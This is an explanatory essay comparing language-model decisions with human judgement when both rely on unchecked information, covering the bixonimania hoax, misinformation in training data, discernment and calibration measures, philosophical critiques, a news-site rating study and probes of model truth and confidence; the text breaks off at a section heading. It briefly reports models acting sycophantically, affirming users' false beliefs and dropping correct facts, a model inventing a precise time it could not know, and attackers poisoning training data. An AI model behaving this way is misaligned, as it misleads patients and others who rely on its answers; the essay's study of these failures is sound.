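# Can machine decisions be as good as human judgement when they rely on unvetted information?

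## What is being compared, and how to tell a good decision

People now ask language models many questions that they used to ask a doctor, a lawyer or a well-read friend. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, usually with further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. The usual objection to letting these systems make or guide decisions is that human judgement draws on experience, intuition and values, whereas the models learned from unchecked online text. The usual reply is that people also rely on unchecked information, which often misleads them. Neither point settles the question, because "as good as human judgement" can mean several things and the human in question can be almost anyone.

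Suppose a patient with sore, itchy eyes and pinkish eyelids asks both a doctor and a chatbot what is wrong. Both look up the symptoms and find the same pages: some hospital advice, a shop selling blue-light glasses, and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about bixonimania, a made-up condition supposedly caused by staring at screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it with her team, and starting in early 2024 they planted it in two blog posts and the two preprints. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April of that year, answers from Microsoft's Copilot described it as "intriguing and relatively rare", and answers from Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

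The hoax contained obvious signs that it was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one of the papers contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up". Human researchers still cited it. Osmanovic Thunström recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that an article in a peer-reviewed journal mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition. She also says that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions before bixonimania. This was a single demonstration on the chatbots of the time, with no count of how often they erred, so it cannot show whether people or chatbots are more gullible. It does show both failing on the same documents, which is the situation at issue here.

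Judgement here means reaching a conclusion about what is true or what to do when no fixed rule settles the matter. A decision is the commitment that follows, such as prescribing the drops or waiting a week. It depends on more than facts, since two doctors who agree on the diagnosis can still disagree about whether a small risk is worth taking. Unvetted information consists of claims that nobody competent has checked before the decision-maker relies on them. Most of these claims may well be true. They can also look vetted when they are not, as bixonimania did after a journal mentioned it.

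### How unchecked claims get in

The order of the stages in building a language model matters more for this argument than most other details. Commercial developers seldom disclose their full training data. They usually share the date when collection stopped, the size of the collection and its main sources, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). The clearest view therefore comes from an open project, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which released the data and code for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and similar material. The developers then continued with 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, less than 2% of the first amount, which included much mathematics, code and question answering.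 Post-training followed, using worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose answers a program can check. Developers therefore do vet some of the training data, mostly in the later stages, and most strictly where a program can check the answers.

The objection concerns pretraining text. Tanise Pagnan Ceron, a research fellow at Bocconi University, writes that most of the web pages come from blogs and forums that nobody checked for accuracy, and that news outlets, Wikipedia, books and peer-reviewed articles make up only a very small portion. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) examined twelve disputed or debunked medical claims. It searched three public training collections for documents that mention both halves of each claim, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify samples as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. In Dolma,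 the collection behind an earlier Olmo model, 31% of the documents that either supported or opposed a link between vaccines and autism supported it, an estimated 46,000 documents. The share was 61% for fluoride and cancer, and 4% for microchips in vaccines. The supporting pages came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Jia and colleagues point out that filters at this scale typically remove profanity and hate speech, while methods for catching politely worded medical falsehoods remain underdeveloped. A later section covers how such text affects a model's answers.

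Unvetted information can also enter through retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, for instance by web search, and the model draws on them when it answers. Osmanovic Thunström attributes her result mainly to Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages that feeds most training collections, but the dates suggest that search was at least partly responsible. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, and its makers had to gather the data before that. The bixonimania pages were at most a few months old when Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, repeated them. The difference matters because a developer can remove a bad page from search results in a day, while whatever a model absorbed in pretraining stays until further training displaces it. *HealthContradict* (2025) tests retrieval on its own by giving models correct,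 incorrect and conflicting health documents and measuring whether they use the correct ones, resist the incorrect ones and decide between the conflicting ones. Its models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the scores don't show how the largest systems would perform.

Users bring in claims too, often without noticing. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models, all small by current standards, whether there was any evidence for each of their twelve false claims, 10% of the answers supported the claim. When they asked how the treatment works or how the harm comes about, which takes the claim for granted, 31% did. Each percentage is based on only about four dozen answers, but the gap is wide. Researchers call the general tendency sycophancy. As *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors* describes, a model affirms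 what the user already believes and may even withdraw a correct fact that contradicts it. *When helpfulness backfires* attributes models' compliance with false medical requests to a conflict between two aims of training, honesty and helpfulness, in which helpfulness gets too much weight.

Hallucination, where a model invents a fact or a source, is a different fault. It can happen even when every input is true, so perfect vetting would not by itself remove it.

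People receive unchecked claims through testimony, which in philosophy covers anything learned because someone else said or wrote it. Much of it now comes through the media. People tend to remember a claim but forget its source, so a doctor may recall that a drug is risky without recalling whether that came from a trial, a colleague or a headline. Training does not fully protect against false claims. *Implementing Large Language Models to Support Misconception-Based Collaborative Learning* gives the example of a Houston physician who told more than 50,000 followers in 2022 that there was no medically valid reason for vaccination. Machines receive claims by roughly parallel routes, with pretraining corresponding to memory, retrieval to reading, and the user's prompt to the patient's own story. However, what happens to a claim after it arrives may differ a great deal, and critics of machine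 judgement base their case on that difference.

### What "as good as" can mean

The simplest measure of a decision-maker is accuracy, or how often its conclusions are right. But a sensible decision can end badly through bad luck, and some errors do far more damage than others. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), nine board-certified physicians rated model answers to health questions separately for validity, quality of information, reasoning and harm. When researchers do not rate such qualities separately, an appealing one such as empathy can be mistaken for an essential one such as accuracy. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues that compared chatbot and physician replies to patients on a public forum. Evaluators preferred the chatbot's replies for quality and empathy, but nobody in the study separately assessed whether the replies were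 accurate.

Discernment is how much more often someone accepts true claims than false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) computes it as the average accuracy rating people give to true news minus the average they give to false news. If most claims are true, a person who believes everything is right most of the time but still has a discernment of zero.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If a doctor is 80% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses, about eighty should prove correct. This matters because people who receive advice must decide how far to rely on it, and a confident tone gives them no warning that an answer may be wrong. *The Polite Liar* includes an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo to the minute, then conceded, when the user objected, that it had no access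 to a clock. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, because a forecaster who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone predict the result.

Good results on everyday claims do not guarantee resistance to deception, which is the ability to recognise false claims deliberately written to look true. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models and found that safety filters could not reliably tell true medical claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language. Attackers can also plant false material in a model's training data, as *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes.

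The remaining measure is accountability. Someone may have to justify a decision with reasons that another person can check, and answer for it if it goes wrong. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* notes that when a system cannot explain its decisions, its errors are harder to find and correct. A doctor can lose a licence over a reckless prescription, but a chatbot cannot be penalised in this way, so the responsibility has to fall on whoever built it, deployed it or relied on it. A model could therefore match a doctor on accuracy and still not be an acceptable replacement.

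### Two readers with the same discernment

These measures can conflict even when no deception or confidence is involved. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims are true. Reader A accepts 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Reader B is stricter and accepts 50% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected (of 950) | 285 | 475 |
| False claims accepted (of 50) | 15 | 5 |
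| Total errors | 300 | 480 |
| Discernment | 40 points | 40 points |

B accepts a third as many false claims as A but still makes 180 more errors, because B rejects so many true ones. They differ in response bias, a general leaning towards believing or doubting claims, whether or not they are true. Their discernment is equal only if it is measured as the percentage of true claims accepted minus the percentage of false claims accepted. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical treatment of yes-or-no judgements, separates a reader's ability to tell true claims from false ones from the reader's threshold for accepting a claim. On its usual assumptions, B's ability is slightly better (a sensitivity of 1.28 against 1.05). If B relaxed enough to accept 30% of the false claims, as A does, B would accept about 78% of the true ones and make about 230 errors.

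The proportions are fairly realistic. In *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) conclude that participants in experiments accept roughly 60% of true news and 30% of fake news, meaning that they say they believe it or find it accurate. This is the appendix to *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, in which they estimate that misinformation makes up about 5% of people's news diets, based on evidence mostly from the United States and Europe. In their simulation, persuading everyone to reject all misinformation helped about as much as raising the acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61%. Their own formula requires a rise of about 1.6 points, which is still much smaller than the matching fall in acceptance of fake news from 30% to zero.

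A's advantage, though, depends on true claims being common. With equal numbers of true and false claims, A and B make 300 errors each. If 61% of the claims were false, matching the share of fluoride documents in Dolma that take the wrong side, B would make 256 errors and A still 300. A strict reader like B therefore suits parts of the web where false claims predominate, but does badly with a good newspaper, where most claims are true.

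Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful, which cannot be right, because a reader who believed all 1,000 claims would make just 50 errors and beat both A and B. Suppose accepting a falsehood is several times as harmful as rejecting a truth. Believing everything does the least harm of the three policies if the multiple is below about 8, A does the least if it is between 8 and 19, and B does the least if it is above 19. Acerbi and colleagues doubt that the multiple is often large, arguing that every falsehood can be answered by a correction, so accepting the correction does as much good as accepting the falsehood would do harm. That seems fair for news that people merely hold opinions about. It is less convincing for a patient who will act only if some page persuades him to, since doubting everything leaves him where he was and believing one bad page may poison him.

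### Which human is the yardstick

An average person, an expert, and an expert with time and colleagues can give three different answers to the same question, and a model may do better than one of them and worse than another. The bixonimania preprints show how much time alone can matter. A specialist who reads as far as the methods section discovers the joke, but not when copying a reference from a list at the end of a long day. Having other people involved also matters. Pfänder and Altay found that about 80% of the individual participants for whom they had data rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they also cite work in which even small groups of laypeople did as well as professional fact-checkers.

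People who compare machine and human judgement often pick a particular kind of human without saying so. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a survey in six countries in which majorities generally preferred human deciders to algorithms. One question offered a holiday recommendation from either an algorithm or a travel agent with 30 years in the business, so the alternative to the algorithm was an experienced professional rather than an ordinary person. The answers also show only whom people prefer, not who recommends the better holiday. Some fields have begun to insist on disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test, how they were recruited and under what conditions they worked, or to explain why there was no human comparison.

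The comparison needs to specify the machine as precisely as the human. On a test of hospital shorthand by Jia and colleagues, Flan T5, an older open model, got 38% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96%, and both models are now old. A conclusion about "AI" based on Flan T5 would be a poor guide to how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet performs.

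## The case that machines lack judgement

People who deny that machines have judgement hold that judging is an act that requires a body, a past and something to lose. On this view, a program can reach the same answer as a person without judging. They seldom base their case on how many errors machines make. The view is much older than language models, and its classic statements make rather different claims.

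Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the tradition its slogan in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone can explain how. His earlier *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees ribs, a heart and some blotches, and the radiologist's commentary seems to match nothing in the images. After some weeks of looking at X-rays while the radiologist talks, the student begins to see the lungs. Reading a transcript of the lectures would not have had that effect. If much expert knowledge is like this, a system that learns from text learns only from the part that experts have written down.

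That argument applies most strongly to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, because their programmers had to interview specialists to get explicit rules. Language models, by contrast, learn regularities that no writer set out to explain, including the rules of English grammar, which most native speakers follow without being able to recite. So they do acquire tacit knowledge of the kind that leaves traces in text, though some kinds, such as the feel of a swollen gland under the fingers, leave very few.

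The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began his attack on AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and expanded it in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages of learning a skill. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor set, while an expert feels when to change and drives worse when made to consult the rule. Intuition in this sense is recognition built up over thousands of cases in which the learner had something at stake. Dreyfus's original target was rule-based programs. In the 1992 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he took neural networks more seriously but argued that a network would group new cases as people do only if it shared their bodies and needs.

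Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a computer should not judge court cases, even if it reached the same verdicts as a human judge, because its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. He was responding to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He was a computer scientist at MIT who had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and it disturbed him that people confided in it.

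In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. He calls what computers do reckoning, which is calculation over representations, often far beyond human speed and reach. Judgement, in his sense, also requires commitment to the world those representations describe. Someone who judges treats a mismatch between belief and fact as a failure and cares enough to correct it. Smith doubted that the AI methods of his day, or any then proposed, would produce a system that did this.

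A machine that performed well enough would refute Dreyfus, at least about the task in question, but no level of performance would refute Weizenbaum. Recent versions of the case mix the two kinds of claim, which makes them harder to assess than they look.

### Seven differences

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) rework the argument that machines lack judgement to apply it to language models. They split human judgement into seven stages, from taking in a scene to committing to a conclusion, match each with a step in a model's processing, and find a difference at every stage. The table applies these differences to the patient with sore eyes from the previous section.

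| Difference | People | Language models | The patient with sore eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and from contact with others | Start from text | The doctor sees the eyelids; the chatbot has the word "pinkish" |
| Parsing | Take in a situation as a whole | Cut a string of text into tokens | The doctor notices the patient squinting at the window; the chatbot receives only what the patient typed |
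| Experience | Remember events and have an early grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations between words | The doctor recalls last spring's run of allergies |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own | The doctor dreads missing a serious infection and looks again |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations in text | The doctor asks whether the eyes improve on days away from screens |
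| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can hold back | Must produce an answer | The doctor has never heard of bixonimania and looks into it; the chatbot explains it |
| Value | Stake their identity and morals on a conclusion | Predict likely words | The doctor weighs the side effects with the patient and answers for the choice |

Quattrociocchi explains the idea behind the table more simply in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He asks the reader to imagine discovering that a trusted doctor has never encountered a body, and has only read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. The doctor's explanations would be as fluent as before, but most patients would stop relying on them.

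The evidence for the seven differences varies in strength. On grounding, Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that a model reading a transcript may take "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark, because it lacks the speaker's voice and face. That is a real handicap, although a doctor on the telephone shares part of it, and many current models accept images and sound. They reply that these models only receive processed data and never explore anything. Their best-known parsing example, a tokeniser that splits "therapist" into "the rapist", is weak because the result depends on how the rest of the network uses the pieces. Their point that tokenisers can mishandle prefixes that signal negation is more worrying in medicine, where "afebrile" means "without fever".

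For causality they cite experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships than on familiar ones, as one would expect if the models had learned what people usually write about causes. For motivation they cite an odd result about post-training. Models answered that a woman should not be harassed to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, yet accepted that she might be tortured to prevent one. On their reading, human ratings had taught the models to avoid one kind of sentence without giving them any concern for the woman. (Tests of moral judgement come later.)

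All seven rest on an argument about how models produce text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this as a random walk on a graph, in which the tokens are points and the probabilities are the paths between them. The procedure treats true and false continuations alike. A false sentence is therefore not a malfunction, and true sentences appear when likely wording happens to match the facts. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but on this view it is still estimating how likely the wording is.

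### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term epistemia for a state in which plausible wording takes the place of checking whether a claim holds. They contrast search engines, which returned a list of documents for users to compare, with chatbots, which give one finished answer. The user then feels that they know something, although neither the user nor the machine has done the work that normally justifies a belief.

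They argue that epistemia "persists even when systems are factually accurate". Their concern is that people stop evaluating claims, which can happen just as easily when the claims are true, and perhaps more easily, since users have little reason to check a system that is usually right. They distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. They see automation bias as misplaced trust in something that could in principle deserve it, whereas they think a language model has no beliefs that could be right or wrong. They accept that retrieval and other tools reduce some errors, but say these tools may worsen the problem by making the answers more persuasive.

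This position is strong partly because little could count against it. If a model can be accurate and well calibrated and still have epistemia, then no test of its answers can show that the epistemia has gone. Yet the same paper calls for tests of whether models abstain when they should and whether their conclusions change correctly when a cause changes. A model that passed would presumably have some of the mechanisms that the paper says models lack. Experiments could therefore test several of the claims that support the thesis, although the thesis itself is philosophical.

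### The news-site experiment

The main experimental support comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* by Loru, Nudo and colleagues, published in the journal PNAS in October 2025, which also has Quattrociocchi as an author. The researchers asked six models to label news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages, without giving examples or a definition of reliability. The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and older Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers then compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news outlets on set criteria such as correction policies and openness about ownership. The final set held 2,286 English-language sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

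The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of them and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, or more than 400 sites. Like the strict Reader B in the previous section, these two models accepted little that was unreliable but rejected much that was sound. A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, covered 916 of the sites and includes a middle grade. The models often matched its highest and lowest ratings more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated about three-quarters of the sites with the middle grade as unreliable.

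The errors had a political pattern. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. When asked which words on a homepage had mattered, they often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable sites and, in two models, "local news" for reliable ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training text, so models may reject a sober conservative paper because it shares vocabulary with conspiracy sites. This is the study's best evidence for their thesis, because word associations seem to have outweighed the quality of the reporting. The word lists are still only indirect evidence, since the words a model lists may not be the ones that drove its answer.

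Loru and colleagues also gave models only each site's web address. Gemini's F1 score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged sites that deserve the flag and recall is the share of deserving sites that receive it. If 100 sites are unreliable and a model flags 120 sites, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is 0.82. A perfect score is 1, but even putting the same label on all 2,286 sites would score 0.65 or 0.68, depending on which label is the target. The address alone was enough for more than half of Gemini's advantage over that baseline and most of GPT-4o mini's.

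Loru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may recall what they learned about an outlet rather than assess what is on the page. That seems right, but it is odd to count it against them as judges, because people also rely on reputation. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi includes a reader's expectations about a source, such as its record of careful reporting, among the things people properly use to judge it. Readers do this when they check an article less carefully because they know the outlet, and NewsGuard exists to rate outlets for readers who lack the time to do it themselves. Relying on reputation becomes dangerous, for models and people, when the reputation is out of date, when an impostor copies a trusted name, or when the site is too new to have one. Putting one outlet's articles under another outlet's address would show how far a model, or a person, relies on the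 name over the content.

To compare machines with people, Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian-speaking adults with no training in assessing sources. Each participant chose and ranked five of six criteria: factual accuracy, ownership transparency, author accountability, diversity of perspectives, manipulative language and professional writing. Participants then visited six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, rated the site on their chosen criteria and answered whether it was reliable. The session took 15 to 20 minutes, or about three minutes per site. A chain of agents (programs that use a language model to carry out steps such as fetching pages) followed the same procedure using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some sites blocked the agents, which left 27 of the 37 sites for comparison.

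The agents caught every unreliable site but rejected many of the reliable ones. The people did worse, rating about the same share of unreliable and reliable sites as reliable, so their discernment was close to zero. The agents rated as unreliable 77% of the sites that people rated as reliable, but this is weak evidence against the agents because the people's answers bore so little relation to NewsGuard's.

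The agents and the human participants both put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured ownership transparency, which professional fact-checkers also look into, while the participants seldom chose it and gave more weight to tone and writing style. The theory of epistemia attributes the same reliance on how something sounds to people who trust chatbots.

Loru and colleagues still conclude that human ratings of accuracy probably reflect comprehension and deliberate reasoning, and that the models' ratings reflect word associations, though their comparison measured neither process. The Scientific American essay goes further, describing 50 people and six models rating sources and justifying their ratings, with the people appealing to facts, past events and experience. But Loru and colleagues compared the people only with the Gemini agents, and the people expressed their views by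 ranking criteria and choosing numbers on a scale.

All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini were cheaper versions even then. Their error rates are a poor guide to the systems people use in late 2026. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would still apply their argument to newer models, because they hold that greater scale changes the fluency of the output but not the underlying process.

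### Comparing like with like

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept that fluent answers can take the place of checking, and that a language model has no lived world, no purposes and no responsibility for what it produces. They object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a model on its own with a person who has a body, a career, colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes. The comparison leaves out the model's search tools, instructions and users, and the organisation that decides what to do with its output, so a large gap was bound to appear.

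The case also relies on a flattering picture of human judgement. People often reason from correlations, misread social situations, are overconfident and fail to suspend judgement when they should. Cabitza and Colombo argue that human knowledge is often reliable because records, replication and hostile reviewers make up for these failings, so it is unfair to credit individuals with that reliability. The 50 participants in Rome fit this argument well, since they had little time and lacked most of those aids.

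Cabitza and Colombo add that a component can contribute to knowledge without understanding anything. A telescope does not perceive and a database does not remember as people do, but astronomers and archivists could not work without them. Their main example is a clinician who uses the same language model in two ways. In the first, the clinician asks it a question. In the second, the system retrieves the relevant passages of an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict and requires the clinician to verify and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. The second arrangement lets others check how the result was reached and makes a person responsible for it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues see such additions as compensating for what the model lacks, whereas Cabitza and Colombo think any claim, human or machine, gains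 its credibility through such an arrangement.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the seven differences rule language models out of serious work. It is a weaker argument for handing the decision over, because in the better arrangement a clinician still checks and signs. It also offers little support for relying on a chatbot alone at home, where the patient has no clinician to check the answer. The telescope comparison also omits a difference in how errors appear. An astronomer can see the blur when a telescope is out of focus, but a language model's prose is usually as clear when it is wrong as when it is right.

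### Do models represent truth, and do they register doubt?

In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi writes that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place". Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that they don't monitor their own thinking at all, and that a model's "I'm not sure" is only a form of words. Recent experiments go against both claims as stated.

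The random-walk picture does not settle whether machines can exercise judgement. As Cabitza and Colombo observe, each probability depends on the whole preceding text and on many layers of processing, so the model is not following fixed paths between words. Outputting probabilities also does not limit what a system may compute to arrive at them. To reliably predict the answers to sums that were not in its training data, such as "37 + 15 =", a system has to do something equivalent to adding.

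Researchers look for a representation of truth in a model's internal state. As the model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 per token in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true. Researchers fit the weights on sentences they have labelled true or false, then test the probe on other sentences. If the probe classifies those accurately, the activations carry information that separates true sentences from false ones, along what researchers call a truth direction.

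*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested this at every layer of four small open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. For simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were almost perfect from the early or middle layers on. But in some early layers, a probe fitted to plain statements misclassified nearly all the negated versions, because it had picked up some surface feature of the wording. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both accurately. For arithmetic, and for statements about how many of five cities are in Germany, the signal emerged in much later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when checking a statement requires the model to work out and hold intermediate results. Telling the model to assess correctness also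 changed the directions.

Larger models do better, at least on negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones for all six topics tested in Llama 2 7B, but worked for all six in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The claim that models cannot represent truth is therefore wrong for simple facts and needs to be narrowed.

A narrower reading is that the probes may detect what nearly everyone writes rather than what is true. For the location of Paris the two coincide, so a probe that detects either would look the same. The arithmetic results weigh somewhat against this reading, since few people have ever written down that (37 + 15) ÷ (12 − 8) = 13, but the probes were also less dependable there. On contested medical claims, common opinion can be wrong, so a signal for it would give no protection against unvetted text. A probe also shows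 only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tested whether models act on their own doubt. They gave models 1,000 hard factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, with four possible answers each. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen answer, then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, was much more likely to abstain where its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. When the researchers asked the models to put their confidence into words, those statements also helped to predict abstention.

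Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by altering the model's confidence directly. In Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they averaged the activations from 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average from 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference to the model's activations on new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7% when pushed towards high confidence. However, they defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the adjustment may have acted partly on the model's readiness to abstain rather than only on its confidence in its answer. They attributed about two-thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how the model acted on it.

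The option to abstain had a modest practical benefit. Without it, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. With it, the model answered only 43.4% of them and got 69.1% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. The model made poor use of its confidence, which distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than its decisions to abstain did. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, if GPT-4o had answered only the 43.4% of questions on which it was most confident, it would have got more than nine in ten of them right.

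Several details limit the result further. The confidence figures became calibrated only after the researchers heavily flattened GPT-4o's raw probabilities, using a separate 1,000 questions with known answers. Someone reading a chatbot's reply has no such correction. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on just 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Gemma at first largely failed to follow an instruction to abstain below a stated level of confidence, and complied only after they reworded the prompt, so whether it abstained depended partly on how the instruction was phrased.

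Even a model that used its confidence signal perfectly could still be wrong, because this kind of confidence reflects how firmly the model has learned an answer. If the training text repeats a falsehood often enough and nothing corrects it, the model may be as sure of the falsehood as of a fact. A model can use metacognition to detect that it has learned little about a subject, but not that its sources were wrong.

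### If the decisions were equally good

Even if a future model matched good doctors on every measure in the previous section, the seven differences would still matter as evidence to someone who cares only about results. A test covers a sample of cases, and how a system reaches its answers is often the best guide to what it will do outside that sample. For example, two raters of news sites could have the same F1 score while one of them relied on political vocabulary. That rater would fail as soon as the vocabulary changed, and until then its mistakes would all fall on the same kind of outlet. Process matters less as evidence when testing is broader and includes cases designed to make such shortcuts fail.

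Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that a correct answer can harm people by teaching them to accept fluent text without grounds for believing it. But a patient who takes a doctor's word relies on the doctor's judgement instead of exercising their own. The standard that matters seems to be that the answer was checked somewhere and that someone could find out where. A model's answer can meet that standard if a competent person has compared it with the sources it comes with, or if a program has verified it, as is possible for many problems in mathematics and computer code. An answer without either kind of check does not meet the standard, however often such answers are right.

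Evidence about accuracy cannot answer Weizenbaum's objection, because people may want more than the correct outcome from some decisions. A prisoner asking for parole might reasonably want a decision from someone who understands what another year in prison means, and might not accept a more accurate machine as a substitute. The objection is much less plausible for a diagnosis of sore eyes, where the patient wants almost nothing from the doctor's judgement except that it be correct.

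## The case that people are misled too

The usual reply on behalf of machines, that people rely on unchecked information too, is a parity argument, which means that it asks for one standard on both sides. It has four steps:

1. Most of what anyone knows came from other people, and the knower never checked it.
2. If relying on unchecked claims disqualified a decision-maker, it would disqualify every human being.
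3. Hardly anyone thinks that every human being is disqualified.
4. So relying on unchecked claims does not disqualify a decision-maker, and an objection to machines has to concern how they handle those claims.

This is a modest conclusion. Even if the argument works, machines might still handle unchecked claims much worse than people do.

### Taking someone's word for it

People clearly rely on information they have not checked themselves. A woman knows her date of birth only because her parents told her, and her doctor prescribes drugs based on trials that strangers ran. David Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. He thought experience justified it, because people observe that witnesses usually get the facts right, and that they should trust a particular witness according to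 his character, his motives and how likely his story is.

Nobody has personally observed nearly enough to judge how reliable most testimony is. A person who has checked a few hundred weather forecasts against the sky still has little basis for deciding whether to believe historians or chemists. C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that most of the experience Hume relied on is other people's, which we know about only through more testimony.

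Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, thought that we trust others before experience gives us reason to. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) he described two matching dispositions, to tell the truth and to believe what we are told. If trust grew out of experience, he argued, small children would have the least of it, but they have the most and lose some as they meet liars. Without the disposition to believe, he wrote, most people could not find reasons for believing "the thousandth part of what is told them".

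Hume's account suits the parity argument better than Reid's. If a good record justifies trust in a witness, a good measured record could justify trust in a model. Reid thought people may believe others without checking because people naturally tend to tell the truth, but nobody has shown that a system trained to predict text has this tendency.

John Hardwig extended the point to experts in his paper "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). He described a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have done, or even checked, all the work behind it. Each had good reasons to believe that the others had good reasons, but none could have the full evidence. Hardwig concluded that being rational "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". If he is right, people still have to depend on others however expert they become.

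### Where the parity argument is weak

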